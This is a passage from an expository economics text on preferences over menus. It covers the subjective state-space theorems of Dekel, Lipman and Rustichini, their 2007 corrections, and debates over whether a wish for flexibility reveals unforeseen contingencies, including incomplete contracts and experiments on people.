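Dropping the limit of ½ on steak allows lotteries such as ⅔ steak + ⅓ chicken. In t₁, t₂ and t₃ the best utility from either menu is 4/3, so a diner with the untied tastes values x and x′ at 4 each. A diner with the tied tastes values x at 4.5 and x′ at 4⅔, because she can now get more steak in s₁. Only the second diner prefers x′ to x, so the same preference can't come from both sets of tastes.

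In general, the representation without s₀ gives x and x′ the same value, so the agent is indifferent between them. The representation with s₀ must therefore also give them the same value, despite the extra utility in s₀. Dekel and colleagues show that the same holds for essentially every comparison in which only s₀ differs. The state would then never affect any comparison, which contradicts the requirement that a weak representation contain only relevant states.

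Once the states are fixed, the aggregator u is unique up to changes that don't affect the ranking of menus. The observer can relabel the states, rescale the utilities in one state and adjust u to compensate, or change u at combinations of utilities that no menu yields. He can also apply an increasing function to V, as with any representation.

### Why the representation exists

The existence proof starts with every taste that expected utility allows and discards those not needed to represent the ranking of menus. Continuity makes a menu as good as its closure, and indifference to randomization makes it as good as its convex hull, so the proof can consider only closed, convex menus. By a theorem of Gérard Debreu, a continuous ranking of these menus can be represented by a continuous value function V.

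With K items, a taste is a list s of K utilities. Adding a constant to all of them or multiplying them by a positive number leaves the ranking of lotteries unchanged, so the observer can normalize each list to sum to 0 and have squares that sum to 1. For each menu x, the *support function* records the best that the menu offers to each taste:

σₓ(s) = the largest value of β₁s₁ + … + β_K s_K among the lotteries β in x.

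A closed, convex menu is the intersection of its lower contour sets, so the observer can recover x from σₓ and treat V(x) as a function W of σₓ. This is close to the desired formula, because σₓ lists the best utility in every state and W aggregates the list into one number. However, the states still include every conceivable taste. Dekel and colleagues show that there is a smallest closed set of tastes that is sufficient, meaning that any two menus with equal support functions on that set are equally good. They use that set as the state space and prove that every state in it is relevant.

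If the ranking also satisfies independence, the additive formula follows. By a theorem of Herstein and Milnor, V can be chosen so that the value of a mixture of two menus is the same mixture of their values. The support function of a mixed menu is also the same mixture of the two menus' support functions, so W is linear once the value of the uniform lottery is normalized to 0. A linear function of a finite list of numbers is a weighted sum of them. Similarly, by the Riesz representation theorem, every continuous linear functional on the continuous functions over the space of tastes is an integral against some measure, which here is μ. To apply the theorem, Dekel and colleagues extend W from support functions to all continuous functions on that space. The mistake they later corrected was in this extension.

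### Theorem 2: comparing agents

Because the states are unique, an observer can compare two agents by the tastes attributed to them. Agent 2 is *more uncertain* than agent 1 if agent 1 is indifferent to adding options to a menu whenever agent 2 is. If agent 2 is more uncertain and has finitely many states, they include all of agent 1's. If she has infinitely many, the closure of her state space contains the closure of agent 1's.

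With menus of plain dishes, the three tied tastes and the set of all six tastes could represent the same diner. With menus of lotteries, they represent different diners, and the one with all six tastes is more uncertain than the one with only the tied tastes. The diner with tied tastes and the diner with untied tastes have three states each, but neither is more uncertain than the other. Adding ½ steak + ½ chicken to x₁ matters only to the untied diner, and enlarging x to x′ matters only to the tied one. The comparison therefore depends on whether one set of states contains the other, not on how many states each has.

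Theorem 2 also separates the wish for flexibility from the wish for restrictions. A state is positive if raising the best utility there, with all else equal, can make a menu better, and negative if it can make a menu worse. If adding options strictly helps agent 2 whenever it strictly helps agent 1, then every positive state of agent 1 is positive for agent 2 (up to closure). The same holds for negative states and additions that hurt. An observer can therefore tell whether an agent wants to keep her options open for a given contingency or close them off, which is impossible with plain menus. For additive representations with finitely many states, Kopylov (2009), in *Finite additive utility representations for preferences over menus*, expresses the numbers of positive and negative states directly in terms of the ranking of menus.

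### Theorem 3: the smallest state space

A ranking has an ordinal expected-utility representation if and only if it satisfies weak order, continuity, nontriviality, monotonicity and weak independence (in the stronger version that Dekel and colleagues gave in 2007). If this representation has finitely many states, any other ordinal representation either has the same states or has strictly more, even if its tastes violate expected utility.

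The proof uses lower contour sets again. Let β be a lottery that gives every item a positive probability. For each state s, let L be the set of lotteries that are no better than β in s. Adding any other lottery to L raises the best utility available in s and doesn't lower it in any other state, so the agent strictly prefers the larger menu. Every ordinal representation has to reproduce this preference, and one with finitely many states can do so only if L is a lower contour set for one of its tastes. None of the sets for different states contains another, because their boundaries pass through β at different angles. The lower contour sets of a single taste are nested, so the other representation must have a different taste for each state.

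Minimality makes expected utility more attractive as a restriction, but it requires a strictly increasing aggregator. Dekel and colleagues note in a footnote that the result fails for weak representations. Suppose a diner dislikes not knowing what will arrive, and values a lottery at the higher of its probabilities of steak and chicken. Steak and chicken are then each worth 1, and a coin toss between them is worth ½. She knows how she will rank every lottery on the night, and she never prefers a combined menu to the better of its two parts, so she has no strict preference for flexibility. But her ranking of lotteries violates expected utility. The weak expected-utility representation of her choices has two states, one in which only steak matters and one in which only chicken matters, and the aggregator takes the larger of the two best utilities. An observer who took those states literally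 would conclude that she was unsure of her taste.

The uniqueness theorem therefore lets an observer recover the agent's later tastes, provided that they satisfy expected utility. But her ranking of menus may satisfy every axiom for a weak representation even if those tastes violate expected utility.

### Theorem 4: when values add up

A ranking has an additive expected-utility representation if it satisfies weak order, continuity, nontriviality, independence and a further continuity condition that the 2001 paper omitted. If the ranking also satisfies monotonicity, all the weights are positive. When an additive representation exists, the aggregator in every weak expected-utility representation is an increasing transformation of a weighted sum.

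So we can now tell from an agent's choices whether her aggregator is additive. In Kreps's model, the diner who combined the tied utilities by the rule a₁ × a₂ + a₃ also had an additive representation with different tastes. With lotteries she doesn't. She values {steak} and {chicken} at 3 each. A menu whose only item is a coin toss between them, ½ steak + ½ chicken, gives her utilities of 1.5, 1.5 and 1, so she values it at 1.5 × 1.5 + 1 = 3.25 and strictly prefers it to either dish. Independence and continuity together would make the coin toss exactly as good as either dish, as it is for anyone whose aggregator is additive.

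Additivity also prevents a state from being positive for some menus and negative for others, because each state has one weight with one sign.

### The corrections of 2007

In 2007 Dekel and colleagues, with Todd Sarver as a fourth author, published a corrigendum that strengthened two axioms.

Jacob Sagi found a counterexample to the existence part of Theorem 3. Suppose an agent has two possible future tastes. Fish is worth 0 under both, chicken is worth 0 under one and 1 under the other, and steak is worth 2 under both. She values a menu by multiplying the best utilities it offers under the two tastes. Her preferences satisfy all the original axioms, but {fish} is worth 0 × 0 = 0 and {fish, chicken} is worth 0 × 1 = 0. Adding chicken raises the best utility under one taste without raising the value of the menu, so her aggregator isn't strictly increasing. By uniqueness, no other set of expected-utility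 tastes can represent her preferences with a strictly increasing aggregator.

The original weak independence axiom restricted only strict preferences. If the observer mixes both menus half and half with {steak}, the mixed menus are worth 1 × 1 = 1 and 1 × 1.5 = 1.5, so the indifference becomes a strict preference. The new version also requires mixing to preserve indifference: if x contains x′ and x ∼ x′, then λx + (1−λ)x̄ ∼ λx′ + (1−λ)x̄.

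Christopher Chambers found the mistake in Theorem 4. When Dekel and colleagues extend W beyond support functions, the proof needs W to be bounded, but continuity of the ranking does not guarantee this. Their counterexample is an agent with infinitely many tastes s¹, s², s³, … that get closer and closer to a taste s*. She gives each sⁿ a weight of 1 and, for each one, adds a weight of −1 to s*. The distance from sⁿ to s* is 1/n², so the differences in best utility add up to a finite number for every menu, and V is continuous and satisfies independence. But the total negative weight on s* is infinite, so no measure represents her ranking.

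To exclude such agents, the corrigendum adds an axiom called L continuity. There must be a good menu x*, a bad menu x₍*₎ and a number N > 0 such that, for any ε below 1/N and any menus x and y within distance ε of each other,

(1−Nε)x + Nεx* ⪰ (1−Nε)y + Nεx₍*₎.

If y is better than x but close to it, a sweetener in proportion to the distance is enough to reverse the preference. Given independence, the axiom makes V Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the difference in value between two menus is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them. *Supplement to "Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space"* (Dekel, Lipman and colleagues, 2007) gives a complete proof of the corrected theorem.

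The correction does not affect the result for agents with a preference for flexibility. If the ranking is monotonic, the 2001 axioms are sufficient for an additive representation with positive weights. They are also sufficient when the state space is finite.

### Probabilities over the states

As in Kreps's model, an observer cannot separate how likely the agent thinks a state is from how strong her taste is in that state. Lotteries don't help, because rescaling the utilities of a taste leaves its ranking of lotteries unchanged. The diner who expects to want steak with probability 0.9 and the one who expects to want it with probability 0.1 but would enjoy it nine times as much still rank all menus the same way.

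Dekel and colleagues suggest using something whose value does not depend on the state, such as money. Suppose each menu item combines a dish with a price, and a diner's utility is the utility of the dish, which depends on her taste, plus the utility of money, which doesn't. Suppose also that both diners are risk-neutral about money and value 1 unit of utility at $10. The diner who probably wants steak then values it at $10 when she wants it. The other diner, who expects to want it only one time in ten, values it at $90 when she does.

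Now a chicken restaurant offers steak at a surcharge of $20. The diner who values steak at $10 would never pay this, so the offer is worth nothing to her. The other diner would pay it whenever she wanted steak, gaining $70 each time, so she would pay up to $7 in advance for the option. Their bookings now differ, and the observer can separate the probability of a taste from its intensity. Dekel and colleagues sketch this remedy but leave its axioms to later work. It also requires that the diner value money equally in every state.

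Sadowski uses objective states to identify probabilities. In his leading example, a retailer signs a contract today that sets the range of quantities she may order tomorrow. Tomorrow she will learn privately whether demand is high or low, and everyone will see whether consumer confidence is high or low. The contract can set a different range for each level of confidence.

Suppose both levels of confidence are equally likely, and the retailer thinks that high demand has probability 0.8 if confidence is high and 0.2 if it is low. She is offered a choice between two improvements to the contract, each useful to her only when demand is high. One has size δ and applies when confidence is high, and the other has size ε and applies when confidence is low. She is indifferent between them if 0.8δ = 0.2ε, so ε must be four times δ. The profit she makes from high demand cancels from both sides. The observer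 therefore learns that high demand is four times as likely under high confidence as under low confidence. A similar comparison shows that low demand is a quarter as likely under high confidence as under low confidence. Only the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 satisfy both conditions.

If she thought that confidence had nothing to do with demand, both ratios would be 1 and any probability would fit. Sadowski's axiom of *relevant objective states* rules this out. If adding the items of menu A to menu B is strictly valuable in some objective state, there must be an objective state in which the agent is not indifferent between A and B. Given the probabilities of the objective states, the beliefs about tastes are unique exactly when this axiom holds. The agent has one set of beliefs for each objective state, and the axiom requires as many of these sets to be linearly independent as she has relevant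 tastes. An observer who can list only two objective states can therefore identify beliefs about at most two tastes.

The probabilities of the objective states may come from observed frequencies. Otherwise, Sadowski elicits them using prizes, such as a dollar or nothing, that are each worth the same to the agent in every objective state.

Sadowski's method assumes that consumer confidence changes the retailer's beliefs about demand but not how much she gains from it. He shows that her choices between contracts cannot test this assumption, because any ranking of contracts that can be represented with gains that vary with confidence can also be represented with gains that don't. He acknowledges that the true gains may vary, and that this matters if anyone uses the beliefs to predict what she will order.

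### Uniqueness without lotteries, and what lotteries leave unchanged

Nehring obtains a unique state space without putting lotteries on the menu. His agent satisfies Savage's axioms and ranks acts that assign a menu of plain items to each objective state. His main additional axiom, indirect stochastic dominance, expresses a preference for more opportunities in expectation. He replaces the expected-utility restriction on later tastes with the requirement that each taste have only two utility levels, so that it divides the items into good and bad. Dekel and colleagues note that his states are unique under that restriction, but that there are typically more of them than necessary. A diner who is certain that she will rank steak first, chicken second and fish last can have a single state in their model, but she needs two in Nehring's, one in which only steak is good and one in which steak and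 chicken both are. The states an observer attributes to her therefore depend on which restriction he imposes, although each restriction gives a unique answer.

Leandro Gorno examined whether the use of lotteries excludes any rankings of ordinary menus. The working paper version of *Additive representation for preferences over menus in finite choice settings* (Gorno, 2010) proved that every ranking of menus from a finite set extends to a linear and continuous ranking of menus of lotteries. The published version (Gorno, 2016) concludes that the lottery structure places no extra restrictions on choices between deterministic menus, though this can fail if the modeller adds further axioms. So a diner's choices between ordinary restaurants can't, on their own, contradict the basic additive model of Dekel and colleagues.

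## The argument that the states stand for unforeseen contingencies

Kreps's 1979 theorem and the 2001 theorems do not require the agent to have overlooked anything. The diner waiting for a medical test result satisfies the conditions of both, though she faces nothing unforeseen. Kreps made the link to unforeseen contingencies in *Static Choice in the Presence of Unforeseen Contingencies* (1992), where he asked what behaviour would reveal "a self-aware inability to predict all future contingencies". He proposed looking at how much flexibility a person wants to preserve. He argued that someone who knows that unforeseen things may happen will be unwilling to commit today to everything she will do later, even if the commitment can vary with every contingency she does foresee.

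### A menu for each state she can describe

In this version of the model, the agent has a list S of situations that she can describe. A contract f assigns a menu f(s) to each situation s on the list, and if s occurs she has to pick from f(s). She ranks contracts instead of menus. In their 1998 survey, Dekel and colleagues report that under certain axioms Kreps obtained a set T of subjective states, and a utility U(b, t, s) for every item b, such that this formula represents her ranking:

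V(f) = the sum, over all s in S and all t in T, of the largest U(b, t, s) among the items b in f(s).

Now s is a state that she can describe, and t is a subjective state. She knows that each s is an incomplete description, so she acts as if she splits it into finer cases, one for each t. Dekel and colleagues suggest reading the pairs (t, s) as her estimate of the true list of states. If S has only one member, a contract is a menu and the formula is the 1979 one.

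Their example of the umbrella and the revolution in Haiti shows what the formula does. A man can use his money to buy an umbrella, he can save it, or he can invest it in Haiti. The payoffs are:

| | Umbrella | Save | Invest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, revolution | 5 | 0 | −100 |
| Rain, no revolution | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Dry, revolution | 6 | 8 | −100 |
| Dry, no revolution | 6 | 8 | 10 |

Suppose a man considering an investment in Haiti has thought about rain but not about a revolution, so S contains only "rain" and "dry". Today he chooses a contract that limits what he may do tomorrow, when he will know the weather. He can't say what might go wrong in Haiti, but he suspects that something might. He thinks that, whatever the weather, the investment is equally likely to pay 10 or lose 100, and he expects to find out which before he acts. He also thinks that rain is as likely as not. He then has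 two subjective states, one in which the investment would pay and one in which it would lose.

A contract that names one action for each kind of weather is a *contingent plan*. His best contingent plan, buying the umbrella if it rains and saving if it is dry, is worth (5 + 8)/2 = 6.5. If the contract also lets him invest in either weather, he will do so whenever the investment would pay, and the contract is worth (10 + 5 + 10 + 8)/4 = 8.25. He would give up anything less than 1.75 to keep the option to invest, although his plan already covers everything on his list.

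A naive investor would not value flexibility. The survey describes a model by Modica, Rustichini and Tallon in which an agent who has not considered a revolution implicitly assumes there won't be one. He values the investment at 10 in any weather, so he is happy to commit to it today.

Dekel and colleagues conclude that the agent's wish for leftover flexibility "reveals her recognition of unforeseen contingencies", because she would gain nothing from it if she thought her list was complete. The inference needs three premises:

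1. The contract can depend on everything that the agent foresees.
2. Once it does, extra options can get her a better item only if she will learn something more before she picks.
3. Getting a better item is the only reason she values extra options.

If all three are true and she would still give something up for extra options, she must expect to learn something she does not now foresee.

### Who writes the list

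The premise that the contract covers everything she foresees depends on who chooses S. In the formal model, the analyst specifies S as part of the choice problem, deciding which contracts to offer and therefore which situations they can mention.

A second investor reads the news from Haiti every day. She thinks a revolution is as likely as not, and otherwise she has the same beliefs as the first investor. If the analyst offers her contracts that depend only on the weather, she too will give up as much as 1.75 to keep the investment open, and the analyst will attribute the same two subjective states to her. If he then adds the revolution to his list of contingencies, her best contingent plan is to invest if there is no revolution, and otherwise to buy the umbrella in the rain and save in the dry. This plan is worth (10 + 10 + 5 + 8)/4 = 8.25, as much as keeping every option open, so she would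 pay nothing for extra options. The analyst now needs only one subjective state to explain her choices, although her foresight is the same as before.

Adding contingencies to the list is therefore a useful check. If the agent stops valuing flexibility when the analyst adds a contingency, she wanted flexibility because of that contingency. But to run the same check on the first investor, the analyst has to mention a revolution in Haiti, which may make the investor think of it. If it does, the analyst can no longer use the original list, on which the investor's wish for flexibility did reflect something unforeseen. An analyst with a short list can therefore mistake a well-informed agent for one who suspects gaps in her foresight, but lengthening the list can fill the gaps he was looking for.

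Dekel and colleagues (2001) avoid the problem by assumption. For simplicity, their agent conceives of only one situation, "something happens", and knows that this description is incomplete. A contract then has nothing specific to depend on, so the premise is true by stipulation. Their conclusion that a desire for flexibility means the agent perceives other contingencies is conditional on this assumption. An economist who observes a real diner or firm can't stipulate how much they have thought of. Dekel and colleagues credit Ozdenoren with extending several of their results to a finite list of described states.

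Suppose instead that the agent writes the list herself, as Ghirardato emphasizes people have to do in practice. She may still leave out things she foresees. *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (Maskin 2002) lists three reasons why a contract may not depend on everything that matters to the parties. They may be unable to foresee or describe some contingency in advance, writing it into the contract may cost too much, or the court that enforces the contract may be unable to establish whether it has happened. Only the inability to foresee supports Kreps's conclusion.

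For example, a publisher who commissions a book foresees that the manuscript may be dull. When it arrives, she and the author may both be able to tell that it is dull, but neither could prove it to a judge, so they can't write a contract that depends on whether it is dull. She insists instead on a right to reject it. In Kreps's formula, "dull" and "not dull" would be two members of T, like the investor's two cases.

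Economists had a theory of this kind of contract before they applied Kreps's model to it. Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore explained why contracts assign rights to make later decisions. They assumed that the parties observe some facts they can't prove in court. Dekel and colleagues point out that this approach looks very similar to Kreps's, and suggest that the facts a contract leaves out could come from unforeseen contingencies. But if the same formula fits both a foreseen fact that nobody can prove and an unforeseen one, an agent's wish for leftover flexibility doesn't show which of them is the reason for it.

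An agent may also understand a contingency but be unable to describe it precisely enough. In the model of *Unforeseen contingencies*, two parties who want to share a risk know the consequences and probabilities of every event. Each description can mention only finitely many features of the world, and the best way to share the risk depends on so many features, in such a complicated way, that every description leaves out something that matters. The paper calls these contingencies unforeseen. They don't fit the definition in the 1998 survey, because the parties have thought about them, but the parties would still value discretion.

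So we can rely on the premise only if the list includes everything the agent has thought of, including things she could not prove, describe or afford to write down. Otherwise, an observer can conclude at most that she expects to learn something the contract does not mention.

### Learning something before the choice

The argument for the premise about learning is simple. If the agent will learn only which s has occurred, she can work out today which item she would pick in each s and write it into the contract, so further options add nothing. If the first investor expects no news from Haiti before he acts, investing in the rain is worth (10 − 100)/2 = −45 to him. The menu {umbrella, invest} is then worth 5, the same as {umbrella}.

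But he suspects as strongly as before that something could go wrong. He stops valuing flexibility because he no longer expects to find out in time. The value of leftover options depends on how much the agent expects to learn before the deadline, and on whether what she learns could change her choice. Someone who is sure that her list of contingencies has many gaps may place no value on flexibility if she expects to discover them too late. The argument can therefore only go from a wish for flexibility to a recognition of unforeseen contingencies, since an agent who doesn't want flexibility may still recognise them.

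The premise also assumes that the agent can finish her reasoning today. A woman choosing between two health insurance policies may have every fact she needs but still want a week to work out which is better for her. What she learns in that week will come from her own thinking. She can already name both possible results, so she has not failed to foresee anything in the ordinary sense. The boundary between unfinished reasoning and unforeseen contingencies is not sharp, however, because during that week she may also think of illnesses she had overlooked, and those were unforeseen.

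The premise that people value options only for the item they will pick may also fail. A manager may want discretion over next year's decisions because she likes being in charge, even if the contract could settle all of them in advance. Kreps's formula would attribute subjective states to her, as it does to the diner who simply likes long menus, but those states would not correspond to anything she expects to learn.

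### Has she foreseen everything that matters?

Suppose all three premises are true of the first investor. He recognises that he has not foreseen everything, and an observer represents him with two subjective states, one in which investing pays 10 and one in which it loses 100. He has never thought of a revolution. But he has foreseen both of the payoffs he could get with or without one, and has given each the right probability. It is hard to say what he has overlooked that could improve his choice tomorrow.

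In 2001, Dekel and colleagues described the natural way to construct states for someone who knows that her list of external events is incomplete, which is to let each possible ranking of her actions be a state. She cares about external events only because they affect how well she does, so these states cover everything relevant to her. Dekel and colleagues wrote that the construction would "replace unforeseen external possibilities with foreseen payoff possibilities".

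Dekel and colleagues trace the idea to Peter Fishburn, who in 1970 suggested taking actions and consequences as given and constructing the states from them. If the actions are the umbrella, saving and the investment, and the consequences are numerical payoffs, a state is any list of three payoffs, one for each action. By construction, no state can be missing. But Savage's theorem assumes that the agent ranks every function from states to consequences. Analysing a choice among three actions would therefore require the agent to rank every way of assigning a payoff to each list. Almost all of these options would be artificial, and nobody could observe choices between them. Kreps avoided this problem by deriving the states from rankings of menus, which people do choose between.

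The derivation makes the states observable, but it does not settle whether the agent has them in mind. Dekel and colleagues put the question in 2001. If she does foresee all the possible payoffs, does she really have any unforeseen contingencies? They offer two readings:

- *The literal reading.* The agent foresees the set of her possible future utilities and chooses as the formula describes. She has replaced the external events she can't list with payoffs that she can, so arguably she has no truly unforeseen contingencies.
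- *The "as if" reading.* The agent can't imagine the situations that might occur. The formula describes her choices correctly, and the analyst uses it without claiming that she has any such list.

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini wrote, "We remain agnostic on this point," and their terminology reflects that caution. The 1997 working paper version was titled *A Unique Subjective State Space for Unforeseen Contingencies* (Dekel, 1997), and its abstract interprets the representation as a model of unforeseen contingencies. The published article dropped "unforeseen contingencies" from its title and mostly uses "subjective contingencies" instead.

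Both readings raise problems for the claim that the *states* stand for unforeseen contingencies. On the literal reading, the agent foresees the states, and only their causes are missing from her list. On the "as if" reading, the states are part of the analyst's model and don't show what the agent has or hasn't thought of. An observer may still have evidence that she recognises gaps in her foresight, but that evidence comes from the three premises and what she would give up for leftover options. The premises don't mention T, so the theorem adds little to that part of the argument.

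### The comparison with subjective probability

Savage's theorem lets us attribute probabilities to a person without assuming that she has them in mind. Dekel and colleagues accept this for Savage but think the situation is less clear in their own case. Their formula describes an agent who cannot think of all external possibilities as having a coherent view of all payoff possibilities. This description may leave out the limitation they set out to study.

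They also use Savage's theorem to explain why their own is still worth having. Before 1954, John Maynard Keynes and Frank Knight had argued strongly that people behave differently when they don't know the probabilities, so merely asserting that people invent probabilities and then treat them as known would have convinced nobody. Savage instead identified the behaviour that the assertion implies. Economists who found that behaviour reasonable could use his theorem to defend subjective probability, and those who disagreed could look for the axiom at fault. Daniel Ellsberg identified it as the sure-thing principle, which says that a choice between two acts should depend only on the states in which they differ. He gave examples of plausible choices that violate it.

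Dekel and colleagues hope that their axioms will help readers judge whether a subjective state space is a reasonable model of someone who knows that her list of contingencies is incomplete. Assuming the state space would, they say, exclude potentially interesting aspects of unforeseen contingencies "by fiat". With axioms, a reader can ask whether such a person would satisfy them. If she would, the states are a reasonable model of her; otherwise, the axiom she violates shows where a better model should start. In 1998 they noted that nobody had yet found an example for unforeseen contingencies comparable to Ellsberg's for probability, and in 2001 they thought it too early to tell whether the axioms would prove reasonable.

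### When payoffs are enough to write a contract

The two readings predict the same choices for a single agent, but they can have different consequences when two people write a contract. Much of the economics of firms and property rights starts from the idea that contracts are incomplete because the parties can't foresee or describe what will happen. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argue that this inability doesn't matter in most of these models, because the models assume that the parties can forecast the payoffs from their decisions. Such parties can write a contract in terms of payoffs and fill in the physical details later.

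In their simplest example, a seller will supply one unit of some good. The right good will be worth v to the buyer and any other good will be worth nothing, but at the time of signing nobody can describe the right good. Under the contract, the seller will describe a good later, and the buyer will then either accept it and pay v or reject it and pay nothing. The seller has an incentive to propose the right good, since the buyer would reject any other, and an initial payment can divide the gains in any proportion. If v is 100 and the good costs 60 to make, the seller will make 40, so an initial payment of 20 to the buyer splits the gain equally. The parties need to know v, but they don't need to be able to describe the good.

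Maskin later gave an informal account of a harder case, in which the parties also have to invest before they know what the good will be. A producer spends money on research, which raises the value v of the good to the buyer. The buyer spends money on developing an input that lowers the producer's cost c. Once they have invested, both of them know v and c, but the court does not. Their contract has the following steps:

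1. The producer announces the cost, and the buyer announces the value.
2. Each may challenge the other's announcement.
3. If nobody does, they trade at a price equal to the announced value plus the announced cost plus a constant k.

Suppose that the true value is 100, the true cost is 30, and k is −60, so the price should be 70. The buyer would like to announce a value of 70 instead, which would lower the price to 40. If she does, the producer challenges her. She pays him a fine and must then choose between no trade and buying the good for 85. Someone who valued the good at 70 would choose no trade, but she values it at 100, so she buys it, which proves that she lied. If she had told the truth, the producer could not have designed a choice that exposed her, so his challenge would have failed and he would have had to pay a third party twice the fine he collected. If the fine is large enough,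 the buyer tells the truth and the producer doesn't challenge her. The same procedure, with the roles reversed, keeps the producer honest about his cost.

With honest announcements, the producer receives v + c + k and spends c on production, so he keeps v + k minus his research spending. Each extra dollar of value that his research creates goes to him. The buyer gets a good worth v and pays v + c + k, so she keeps each dollar that her input takes off the production cost. Both therefore invest the efficient amount, although no clause of the contract describes the good. If the producer spent 20 on research and the buyer 10 on the input, each ends up with 20.

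The result can fail if the parties can renegotiate when the fine is due, because they might prefer to share it rather than give it to a third party, and the threat then loses its force. Maskin's remedy, which works if the parties are averse to risk, replaces the fine for a failed challenge with a fair gamble for a large sum between the challenger and the other party. The challenger strongly dislikes the gamble, and the other party gains nothing from it on average. Hart and Moore respond to the criticism in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) with a model that they regard as a rigorous foundation for incomplete contracts. According to Maskin, their argument depends on parties who can't commit not to renegotiate and who don't mind risk.

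Maskin and Tirole also require that the contract treat two states the same if they are alike in the parties' payoffs. This condition fails in one of their examples. A worker makes a widget of high or low quality, and effort makes high quality more likely. The widget is blue if he worked and red if he shirked, but nobody cares about the colour. If the parties had foreseen it, they could have agreed to pay him only for a blue widget, and he would have borne no risk. Since they didn't, his pay has to depend on quality, and he may work hard and still earn little. The parties foresaw every payoff and still lost something by overlooking the colour, because it was evidence of effort. Maskin and Tirole reply that virtually none of the models they are criticising rely on cases like this.

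All of this assumes the literal reading. Before they sign, the producer and the buyer must judge whether a constant of −60 will leave each of them better off, which requires forecasts of value and cost. The producer also has to know how much value another dollar of research is likely to create. People who merely rank menus as if they had a list of possible payoffs may have no such numbers to use. Dekel and colleagues draw this conclusion in a footnote. If all the relevant utility possibilities are common knowledge, the parties' ignorance of the physical ones doesn't matter. But the "as if" reading does not seem to allow the use of Maskin and Tirole's mechanism, so whether unforeseen contingencies matter for contracts depends on how one reads the states.

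In 1998 the assumption that people correctly anticipate the utility consequences of future events seemed unreasonable to them under Kreps's interpretation, but they had thought that dropping it was unlikely to have interesting consequences. Maskin concedes that it may be too much to expect real people to forecast their payoffs as his mechanism requires. He thinks that limits on rationality could be a fruitful explanation of incomplete contracts, but in 2002 he knew of no useful model of people with a realistically limited ability to forecast.

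## Other reasons to want a larger menu, and what experiments on people show

People can want to keep their options open without suspecting that they have overlooked anything. They may be waiting for news that they can describe, be unable to make up their minds, or enjoy choosing. Any of these motives can invalidate the argument from flexibility to unforeseen contingencies. That argument assumes that an agent values extra options only for the item she will pick, and that her contract already covers everything she foresees. It can also fail to identify people who expect surprises, because a larger menu has drawbacks too. Economists have looked for several of these motives by having people choose between menus.

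### Risks that people can describe

The simplest rival explanation is foreseen uncertainty, like that of the diner waiting for a medical test result. Dean and McNeill (2014), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, tested it on workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers added pairs of three-digit numbers under three contracts:

- *Low* paid $0.20 for 20 correct sums.
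- *High* paid $0.40 for 50 correct sums.
- *Flex* offered both targets, and the worker could decide while working which one to aim for.

Flex combines the other two menus, so a worker who strictly prefers it to both has a strict preference for flexibility. All subjects first worked under each contract, for up to 15 minutes at a time. They then chose between pairs of contracts for one more session, with a side payment attached to one contract or the other. A subject who turned down a cent to have Flex must have strictly preferred it. The computer carried out one of these choices at random, so subjects had a reason to answer truthfully.

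Of the 239 subjects, 124 gave answers that were consistent enough to use. The others had switched back and forth as the payments changed, or had turned down $0.50, which is more than any of the contracts could earn them. Among the 124, 35% would pay for Flex over both of the other contracts, compared with the 17% expected if they had ranked the contracts at random. Another 32% followed the standard rule, 19% were indifferent, 9% had rankings that went in circles, and only 6% strictly preferred a smaller menu. Dean and McNeill also varied the low target, and 48% of the subjects wanted flexibility for at least one version of it. The 35% is more reliable, because careless answers are more likely to look like a preference for flexibility when there are more comparisons.

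These subjects had little left to overlook, because they had just worked under all three contracts and the last session followed soon after they chose. Dean and McNeill think the subjects were unsure how much they would mind the effort in that session. Dean and McNeill also considered whether subjects wanted Flex because they feared running out of time, but those who had worked too slowly to finish 50 sums were less likely to want flexibility than the others (17% against 39%, a difference that could be due to chance).

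The subjects' earlier work also fits the idea that they wanted particular options. Of those who later paid for Flex over High, 37% had stopped at the low target when they worked under Flex, compared with 9% of those who did not pay. Dean and McNeill take this as support for a theory that links menu choices to later choices.

In a second experiment they added a risk that subjects knew about. The high target was now 30 sums (easy), 70 sums (hard), or a coin toss between the two, and subjects learned the result of the toss after choosing a contract but before starting work. Suppose a worker dislikes each sum as much as losing half a cent. After subtracting the cost of her effort, the contracts are worth the following to her, in cents:

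| | Easy | Hard | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| High | 25 | 5 | 15 |
| Flex | 25 | 10 | 17.5 |

If she knows the target, Flex is only as good as the better of the other two contracts. If a coin toss sets the target, Flex is better than both, because she will do the 30 sums if the target is easy and stop at 20 otherwise. Dean and McNeill found people like her, as they expected. Of the 61 usable subjects (out of 149), 41% had a strict preference for flexibility when a coin set the target, against 23% for the easy target and 16% for the hard one. The sample is small, but both differences are statistically significant. Subjects knew both possible targets and their probabilities, so unforeseen contingencies cannot explain why more of them wanted flexibility with the coin toss.

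An observer could confirm that the coin is the reason by offering the worker a contract that depends on it, giving her High if the target is 30 and Low if it is 70. This contract is worth 17.5 cents to her, the same as Flex, so she would pay nothing extra for Flex. The check doesn't work for the subjects in the main experiment, if Dean and McNeill are right about them. Those subjects could foresee being tired, but nobody can enforce a contract that depends on how tired a worker feels. They would keep paying for flexibility however many contingencies the contract listed, even though none was unforeseen.

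### Indecision

Someone may also postpone a choice because she cannot rank the options. Her preferences are then *incomplete*, meaning that for some pairs of options she neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. Danan (2005), in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, points out that choices straightforwardly reveal a person's preferences if those preferences are complete. If they aren't, she may pick one of two options only because she has to pick something.

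Suppose a woman judges jobs by pay and free time. Teaching scores 2 for pay and 5 for free time, a law firm scores 5 and 2, and a call centre scores 1 and 4. She prefers teaching to the call centre, which is worse in both respects, but she can't rank teaching against the law firm. She is happy to turn down the call centre today but would rather keep the other two options open.

Kraus and Sagi (1999), in *Inter-temporal Preference for Flexibility and Risky Choice*, derive a value for flexibility from preferences like hers. In their model an agent has a set of utility functions, here one for pay and one for free time, and is sure that one option is at least as good as another only if all the functions agree. Later she must choose by a complete ranking that respects the comparisons she was sure of. Kraus and Sagi also require time consistency, meaning that she must not later pick something she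 was willing to give up earlier. They prove that she then values a menu by combining the best it offers under each of her possible later utility functions. If the woman adds the two scores, teaching alone and the law firm alone are each worth 2 + 5 = 7, and a menu with both is worth 5 + 5 = 10. Adding the call centre leaves it at 10.

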